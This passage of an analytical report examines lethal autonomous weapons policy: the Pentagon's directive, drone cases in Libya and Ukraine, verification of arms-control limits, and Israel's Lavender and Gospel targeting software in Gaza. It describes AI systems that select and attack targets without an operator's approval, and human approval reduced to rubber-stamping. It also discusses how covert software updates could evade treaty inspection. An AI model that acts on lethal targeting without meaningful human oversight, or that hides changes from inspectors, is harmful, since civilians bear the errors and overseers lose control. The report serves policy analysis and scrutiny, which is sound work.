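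The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles if the weapons did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target only equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. An uncrewed vehicle can go much deeper into enemy territory than a crewed one, so a weapon that "defends" it there may be hard to distinguish from one that attacks.

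Outsiders cannot easily tell how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers. A foreign government trying to verify American restraint would have little evidence beyond the text of the directive.

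### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

All weapons covered by the directive must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not mean that a human must approve each attack, though people often read it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the directive bans no autonomous weapon and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, was still correcting the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (May 2025).

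The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. For example, a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each shot, while a commander sending a drone over a town may have hours to study the area first.

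A commander can therefore exercise judgment before launch, for example by choosing the weapon, confirming that no civilians are nearby, and limiting the search to a few square kilometres for 20 minutes. To support this, the directive requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended limits, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input.

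The directive's flexible wording suits very different weapons. But it gives reviewers no minimum standard, so two administrations could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite decisions.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow humans to supervise them and to intervene in or end an attack, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Read strictly, the requirements for supervision and intervention could rule out drones that search for targets beyond radio contact. Investigators could examine the records after a bad strike, whereas the directive's definitions alone do not provide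 them with such evidence.

The bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### The Harpy

Weapons that fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon have existed for more than 30 years. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the directive's technical definition.

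The case for classifying the Harpy drone as autonomous is strong when a crew sends it to search an area for radars, because the crew specifies only a kind of target and the drone selects the individual radar. The Pentagon would need senior review to field the Harpy for such missions, since the drone uses explosive force and attacks rather than defends. If a crew instead sent it after one radar they had already located, and it could attack only that radar, the use would look semi-autonomous.

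The Harpy's task is simple by comparison because a working radar broadcasts its position. Finding a tank in a camera image is much harder, since the tank may be under trees or next to a similar vehicle. Modern AI has widened the range of targets a weapon can select, although the legal category does not depend on whether the weapon uses AI.

### A tank formation that scatters

A hypothetical attack described in Just Security tests the boundary between the classes. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to destroy it. Before the swarm arrives, the tanks scatter for cover. The drones then search for them individually.

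At launch, the attack is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a specific target group. The directive's example of such a group is "a particular formation of enemy tanks". The drones may decide which of those tanks to hit first.

Once the tanks scatter, whether the attack is still semi-autonomous depends on what the operator is considered to have selected. If the operator selected specific vehicles, the selection still applies wherever they drive, and the attack remains semi-autonomous. If the operator selected the formation, that group no longer exists, and the drones are now selecting targets themselves. The glossary calls a target group "discrete" but does not explain whether it is still a group when its members separate.

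The most sensible answer depends on what the drones can recognise. If a surveillance aircraft has followed each tank since the formation broke up, the swarm can still attack the vehicles the operator chose. If the drones can recognise only that model of tank, they may attack one that was never in the formation. The attack is then autonomous, because the glossary excludes "a particular model of tank" as a specific target group. Just Security infers this limit from the repeated use of "particular", but the directive states it outright.

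The directive treats some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if military procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. It sets no minimum probability. In an empty desert, a commander could reasonably argue that any tank nearby came from the targeted formation, but that argument would be weak on a front with several armoured units.

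Timing is another difficulty, because officials decide whether a weapon needs review before it enters service, according to its intended use, but this attack becomes a different kind of attack while the drones are in flight. The requirement to stop or consult an operator helps only if the drones have exceeded the commander's limits. If the commander gave them an hour and a large search area, they may still be within those limits. Just Security adds that if the swarm then broke the law of armed conflict, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

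A revised directive could settle much of this by stating that a target group is no longer valid once the weapon cannot distinguish the group's vehicles from others. The swarm would then need a new decision from an operator, or would have to abandon the attack if jamming had cut the link.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 3(a) ordered the defense secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the UN experts adopted paragraph 25.

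It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. It does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, although it may have issued one without publicizing it. No changes to the three classes or the standard of human judgment are known.

The memorandum gives only general guidance on what should change. The updated directive must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit a wider policy of faster adoption and fewer bureaucratic barriers. The policy also requires military AI to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement could conflict with fielding weapons that operate out of contact with their operators, unless the Pentagon accepts limits set before launch as sufficient control.

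The Pentagon is preparing to field many more uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new command to reach initial operating capability. The command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. If many of them can select targets, the Pentagon will have to review far more weapons or rely more heavily on exemptions and waivers.

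### Whether the definition should reach the network

Just Security argues that the update should clarify the existing definitions without replacing them. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group and where new uses of AI belong. This would resolve the case of the scattered tanks and preserve terms that American officers and contractors already use.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader change. They contend that the Pentagon still applies its definition to the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that directs many weapons at once. Ukraine, for example, fields around 400 types of drone and uses battlefield software called Delta to combine their data with information from satellites, acoustic sensors and other sources. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually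 to select targets and assign weapons to them without a human operator.

They would therefore extend the definition to "any agent" that meets the directive's test, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. The directive's wording may already cover some of these arrangements. If a program chooses a target and orders a drone to strike it, the two together can select and engage a target. But the directive excludes systems that are "not weapon systems" and relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". A military service that bought the program separately from the drones could argue that the program needed no review.

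The CSIS proposal would close that gap, so its case for changing the definition is stronger than the case for clarification alone. Just Security partly concedes this, acknowledging that autonomy may come to lie mainly in networks rather than individual weapons. But Bondar and Mande also describe their definition as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. This description is much broader than their proposed wording and could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

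The proposed wording would not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still selects them. The current directive also treats a weapon used against a recommended target as semi-autonomous if an operator approves the target, and its definition sets no minimum time for the operator to consider that decision.

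## Strike drones in Libya and Ukraine

The Pentagon's three classes of weapon depend on who selects the target. The crew that launches a drone knows how its target was selected, but outsiders have to infer this from wreckage, video and statements by interested parties. Since 2020, outsiders have disagreed about how targets were selected by a Turkish drone in Libya, by a Russian drone in Ukraine and in a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airbases.

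### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" these troops and their supply convoys. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the passage.

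The panel attributed the attacks to piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "fire, forget and find". On this account, a crew would launch a Kargu-2 towards the retreating troops, and the drone would find a target with its camera and dive at it without an operator's approval.

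The panel's wording does not establish that any drone attacked on its own. Because the panel wrote "or", a piloted drone could have made any particular attack, and a drone programmed to work without a link to its operator may still have had one throughout. The panel also did not report that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. Press coverage linked the phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's retreating troops, but in the panel's paragraph it seems to refer to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

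Experts who read the report drew different conclusions. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to find targets, a capability STM advertised. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, said the drone could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to link any casualty to one weapon.

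According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied the report and said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it but conceded that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, and the drones' operators in Libya may not have followed them.

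STM's later publicity does not settle the matter. STM says that 20 Kargus under one operator detected and classified targets autonomously at a 2026 exercise. It has also called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but in its own account of a field test, that drone dived "under operator control". The company evidently uses the term for drones that a person still directs in the final attack.

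Paragraph 25 of the UN experts' report uses capability as its test. If the software was already on the drones in Libya, Demir's concession could therefore matter more than his denial. STM says 15 countries now use the Kargu, so any rule about its autonomous mode would also have to apply to the buyers.

### Russia's V2U

The evidence about the V2U is better because Ukraine has captured some. The V2U is a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead of about 3 kg, and Russian crews launch it from a catapult. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published a description of its components on 9 June 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia first used it in combat in February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia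 was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

HUR suggested that the V2U can navigate under jamming by comparing its camera images with images stored on board. HUR said the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", which runs on a small computer with an Nvidia module. After selecting a target, the drone dives almost vertically, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

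HUR also found mobile network equipment, including a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, that would let an operator fly the drone manually. As with the Kargu-2, the early V2U's hardware therefore could not show whether an operator or the drone had selected a target.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

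The missing modem is the strongest physical evidence in the three cases, but it only shows that nobody could control the drone after launch. A cruise missile can also fly without a link, to coordinates that a person chose. The claim that the V2U selects its own targets depends on its software, which, according to CSIS, reportedly includes YOLOv5, an image-recognition program, trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people. Most of these details come from Ukrainian examinations, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

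The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 at Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven drones formed a circle and then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He thought the drones had noticed these targets and decided to attack, and CSIS adds that they deviated from a planned mission. But the attack happened before Ukraine found any V2Us without modems, so an operator could have redirected the drones. CSIS suggests that the drones stayed together by recognising colours painted on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

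If the drones did choose the targets, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The software may have failed to distinguish civilian from military targets, or Russia may have deliberately programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Calibre Defence said it was unclear what Russia had trained the drone to engage.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent small drones against five airbases deep inside Russia. The drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of the bases, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), while the attack on the fifth failed because munitions exploded on the way. President Zelensky said the operation involved 117 drones and the same number of operators, as Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* reports.

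Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile networks, using SIM cards installed beforehand, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If a pilot lost the signal, the open-source autopilot ArduPilot could keep the drone on its path, as Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains.

Accounts of the final approach differ. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on screen, but that the drones could also identify and prioritise targets themselves. National Security Journal cites reports that Ukraine trained the software on hundreds of images of Soviet-era bombers in a museum at Poltava, probably to help the drones hit weak points. The SBU said only that the technology combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention".

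Some observers concluded that the drones had operated autonomously. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* judged from one drone's movements that onboard AI was very likely making decisions. It also considered manual control on site unlikely because Ukraine probably had no operators near the bases. The lack of nearby operators is weak evidence of autonomy if, as CEPA reports, the pilots were working from Ukraine. Lawfare found claims of full autonomy unsubstantiated. Each drone had its own operator, which also suggests human control but doesn't show what a drone did after losing its signal.

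Even if some drones picked an aircraft themselves, Spiderweb might not count as an autonomous attack. A drone told to choose among bombers that planners had already identified at a particular base would be choosing within a specific target group, which both the Pentagon's directive and paragraph 25 appear to allow. A drone told to attack any bomber it recognised would be selecting the target itself, although on an airfield full of bombers the two instructions could produce the same attack.

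### How far AI guidance has spread

Most AI on drones in Ukraine starts working after a person has chosen the target. The operator locks on to a vehicle in the video feed and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming can no longer stop the attack. Breaking Defense (2025) put that stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres. It also reported a finding by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent, definitely had AI guidance.

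CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This reduces the average number of drones an army needs for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two, which roughly matches the study's finding that one or two drones can do what previously took eight or nine.

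These early 2025 figures are rough. They come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the result. The study also describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent, but an increase from 10 per cent would be at least sevenfold. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a success is not always a precise hit. The figures measure how well software reaches a target and are weak evidence of how well it would choose one.

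CSIS found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood drone, now has basic AI guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Once an operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it does not recognise whether the object is a tank or a tractor.

Specialists disagree about how autonomous the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, is. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as independently identifying its targets. CSIS says that people at a ground station select the target and send its position and image to the drone. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied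 footage of one Lancet strike thought a human was probably flying the drone to the end.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets. The later version of the V2U appears to be an exception. Jamming gives both armies a reason to produce more drones that can select targets without an operator, because a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target is otherwise useless.

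### Checking a setting in software

Kallenborn said of the Libyan case that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Inspectors would therefore need evidence other than the airframe to tell whether one had been used autonomously.

The most direct check would be to inspect the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a state could undermine such inspections by updating its software after the inspectors left, across a whole fleet and far faster than it could build missiles. Continuous monitoring might catch this, but CNAS warns that an update meant only to improve performance, made on the eve of a conflict, could set off an alert and lead other states to assume that the agreement was no longer being observed. Inspections would also require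 Ukraine to reveal the AI software on its drones, which it encrypts so that Russia cannot copy it from wreckage.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose that states develop safeguards against tampering and agree on which model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training), code, training data and logs inspectors may see. Logs could have settled the argument about Libya if they had recorded when each drone selected a target and whether an operator approved it. The US Senate's draft defence bill would require American systems to keep similar records.

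But a strike drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes. A piloted drone can first send a copy of its log to the ground station. A V2U without a modem cannot, although records are most needed for drones of this kind, so investigators would get its log only if it failed to explode or was shot down intact.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour common standards for testing how well weapons recognise targets, especially in places unlike those where developers trained them. Each government would test its own weapons, which would protect secrets but depend on governments being honest. Such tests might prevent a mistake like the one some suspect occurred at Velykyi Burluk, but they could not show which mode a crew used on a given day.

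The same paper offers a definition that avoids part of this problem. It would apply extra oversight to any weapon that needs machine learning to function and uses it in targeting or applying force, "with or without human oversight". An inspector would have to establish that the software was present and what it did, but not which setting the crew had chosen. The disadvantage is that the definition could cover thousands of drones whose software only follows a target that a person has picked.

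States could also declare which of their weapons can select targets and under what conditions they use them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for agreed limits on military AI, and that confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, are more promising in the near term. But a government can accurately declare only what it knows about its own arsenal. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages before the Russian state paid for mass production, so an official list from that period might have left them out.

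CNAS also considers limits on features that outsiders can see, such as size, endurance or payload. States worried about small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban would be much easier to verify than limits on software, but it is hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia accepting it while both rely so heavily on small drones.

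Limits on range or flight time would be less burdensome, but those features are harder to measure than they appear. Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered examples of the electric V2U, has put its range at 40 to 60 km on one occasion and 80 km on another. Russian engineers have also replaced the warhead with batteries to make a reconnaissance version that flies much longer. The ICRC's proposed limits on the duration and area of an attack, which Rešlová also reprints, would depend largely on what the crew enters into the software before launch.

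A communications link may be a better feature to regulate. A treaty could require a working link on every drone that searches for targets, and investigators could then identify later versions of the V2U as violations from their wreckage. Inspections would expose weapons that no operator could control, though they would not prove that an operator had used a working link. Armies would resist the rule because a drone that does not depend on a signal is very hard to jam, which is apparently why Russia removed the modem.

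CNAS, like Fujimoto and Benz, also discusses monitoring computing power, which suits large AI models better than drones. The V2U reportedly runs its image recognition on one small commercial module, and Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets. Fujimoto and Benz present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that researchers still need to test.

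### Would a treaty reward cheats?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that no such check would be enough. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. The paper is about AI as a whole and rivalry between the United States and China, rather than drones.

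The article first argues that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (The authors disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.) It then argues that cheating would be one-sided, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese government would make sure its own side did not. The country that complied would also learn less about the forbidden technology than the country that kept developing it. Finally, the article argues that detecting a violation might achieve nothing, since other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it.

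This argument is even stronger for drones. Suppose two armies agree that an operator must approve every target, but both have drones that could attack without approval. When jamming cuts the links, the army that keeps the agreement can no longer attack with its drones. The other can change a setting and continue to attack, and its enemy may never be able to prove that it did. By contrast, someone who cheats on a chemical weapons ban needs a stock of chemicals, which inspectors might find.

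CNAS agrees that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but thinks states could still limit particular uses. It points out that some agreements have worked without formal verification. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons, for example, had no inspectors, and states that observed it did so largely because they feared retaliation in kind. Such restraint only works if each side can tell when the other has broken the rule. A UN panel could not establish that in Libya, but Ukraine may have come close with later versions of the V2U by examining captured drones.

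The history in the CNAS study is also evidence against a rule based on modes. Complete bans, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the Second World War, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, and those limits collapsed in wartime. An agreement that allowed a drone in one mode and banned it in another would have the same weakness.

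Fujimoto and Benz reply that engineers have solved similar verification problems before. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Engineers therefore developed equipment that could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to try something similar for software.

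They acknowledge that this is a long way off. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts. They also expect military AI to be harder to verify than biological weapons, whose treaty still has no inspectorate. Their paper makes a good case for funding research, but it does not show that states could verify a ban on autonomous modes today, and Dodge and Hochberg are right on that point.

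Better detection would not answer their argument about Versailles either, since the problem there was enforcement. But their alternative has a similar weakness. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny advanced hardware to its rivals, while admitting that some hardware gets past existing controls. The V2U, for example, contains an American-designed Nvidia module despite Western sanctions.

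How much an army would lose by obeying a rule that its enemy breaks also depends on the rule. An army that obeyed a ban on drone attacks after the control link fails could lose battles to an enemy that ignored it. A duty to test target recognition before deployment would require some time and money, but the army would have good reason to run the tests anyway, if only to avoid hitting its own soldiers. The danger of cheating is therefore a much stronger objection to the ban than to the testing rule.

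## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israeli army used the programs Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender identifies people who may belong to an armed group, while the Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. Officers then decide whether to attack. Because neither program can fire anything, they are harder to classify than the Kargu-2, which is plainly a weapon.

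### From surveillance data to an air strike

The most detailed public description of Lavender is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Israeli site Local Call. The investigation relies mainly on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

By their account, developers gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics those people shared, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that a machine of this kind could treat as suspicious, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100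 for how likely that person was to be a militant.

People chose the score at which a name became a potential target. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days when the program produced too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the program then listed police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data, which would have made the program more likely to pick out civilians with similar phone use.

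If the program marked someone as a junior militant, an officer checked that the target was male, sometimes by listening to a recording of his voice. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, followed his movements and alerted an officer when he entered his family's home. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a preset limit. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night and with unguided bombs. Sometimes it bombed the house after the man had left, because nobody had checked again before the strike.

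The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes more checks. It says the Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. An analyst, with access to sources including satellite images, intercepted communications and captured documents, examines the basis for each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve any target the analyst identifies. A commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. Before the attack, staff must also assess the expected harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

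*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. That figure covers all strikes, so it does not show how many began with a suggestion from the Gospel.

### The allegations and the army's reply

Before the war, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October it extended the practice to every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

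The main figures do not all have the same support:

| Allegation | Who made it | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | No such kill list existed |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One officer, B. | An analyst independently examines every target |
| About 10 per cent of the names were wrong | Officers citing an internal check | The tools make errors less likely |
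| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers | Staff assess each strike individually |

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The real error rate could be higher. The check tested whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also runs ministries and a police force, and an affiliated civil servant is not necessarily a lawful target. The officers also said that the army sometimes lowered the score threshold, and names with lower scores were probably less reliable than those in the sample. The check also would not have measured mistakes about who was in the house.

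The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the army stopped bombing low-ranking militants in large numbers after one or two weeks, but the army supposedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists only around the end of that period. Other officers said the practice lasted longer. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had also shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage was not independent confirmation.

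The Israeli army called the claims that its systems autonomously select targets "completely false". It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compared this reply with the press account. That description of Lavender is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer who ran Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions, and he does not name Lavender in the published extracts.

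Much of the army's reply describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or commanders relaxed them. The army updated its account in October 2026, but it still includes no figures for how long analysts spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected. The rejection rate would be particularly useful because if analysts accepted nearly every name, including those that later proved wrong, they did little to correct the program's errors.

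The New York Times (2024), in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, later reported that an order issued on 7 October allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This strongly supports the investigation's allegations about civilian limits, but it does not confirm the 20-second reviews.

### Why human approval matters to the definition

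The UN working definition in paragraph 25 applies only to systems that can engage a target without human intervention. Lavender cannot engage a target; an officer approves the name, another officer plans the attack and a pilot drops the bomb. Even a 20-second check is a human intervention, so Lavender would fall outside the definition on either account of how the army used it.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains this boundary. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the civilian only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard, so treating the two kinds of system differently is reasonable as long as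 the safeguard works.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that when an operator passively approves whatever the software recommends, an army is using decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They also point out that the same equipment can serve as either. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. Some experimental programmes connect recommendation software directly to fire-control systems, which leaves even less time between a recommendation and a shot.

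A revised definition could specify what counts as intervention, for example by counting an approval only if the person giving it could see the evidence behind the recommendation and was free to reject it. Lavender would fail this test for junior targets on the officers' account but pass it on the army's. But the test depends on how an army organises its work, so nobody could apply it by examining the software alone. The Pentagon's directive avoids this problem only by accepting even a very hurried approval.

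### What experiments show about approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it on 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, although their other instruments showed the error.

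A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), used a task closer to targeting. In two experiments, more than 500 people in total briefly saw images of possible targets, identified each one as an enemy or not, and then heard the opinion of a robot that agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

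Some people are more prone to automation bias than others. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

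None of these experiments tested intelligence officers in a war. Trained analysts might resist bad advice better than students do, though exhaustion and pressure for more targets could make them more likely to accept it. The results are good evidence that people who approve a machine's recommendations can miss many of its mistakes. They do not show that approval is always worthless, since some people in each experiment rejected bad advice.

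The alleged procedure in Gaza was worse than the conditions in these experiments. The students in the flight simulator failed to use correct instruments that were in front of them, whereas the officers said the army did not require them to look at the intelligence behind a name. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice could not catch that mistake, however alert the officer was. If the account is accurate, B.'s approval was not real control over whether the army had the right person, and better training against automation bias would not have changed that.

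*Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, attributes automation bias to insufficiently trained operators. Training probably helps, but an analyst also needs time and access to the evidence to check a recommended target.

### Could such software protect civilians?

The army says that Lavender and the Gospel give analysts quicker access to relevant intelligence and make their work more precise. Several governments similarly suggested to the UN that AI could make fewer errors than people and help armies understand where civilians are.

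The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) acknowledges that careful use of decision-support systems could reduce harm to civilians. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill. Software could also help staff choose a weapon that would do less damage nearby, or warn troops that civilians were present. These uses differ from Lavender's because they are meant to find reasons for restraint.

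B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement, and a program that applies the same criteria to everyone could be an improvement.

To show that Lavender reduced errors, the army would have to compare its results with those of analysts working on similar cases without it. The army has published no such comparison. Even with a lower error rate, it could kill more civilians using Lavender, because the program made it possible to attack many more people. If analysts working by hand were wrong about 20 per cent of 500 targets, they would make 100 mistakes. A program with half that error rate would make 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000.

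The army's choices about how many civilian deaths to accept and about bombing people at home would have mattered even if the target list had been perfect. Better software cannot correct those policies. Blanchard and Bruun add that speed itself can expose civilians to more attacks in a short time, before anyone discovers they are there.

### Is decision support a means or method of warfare?

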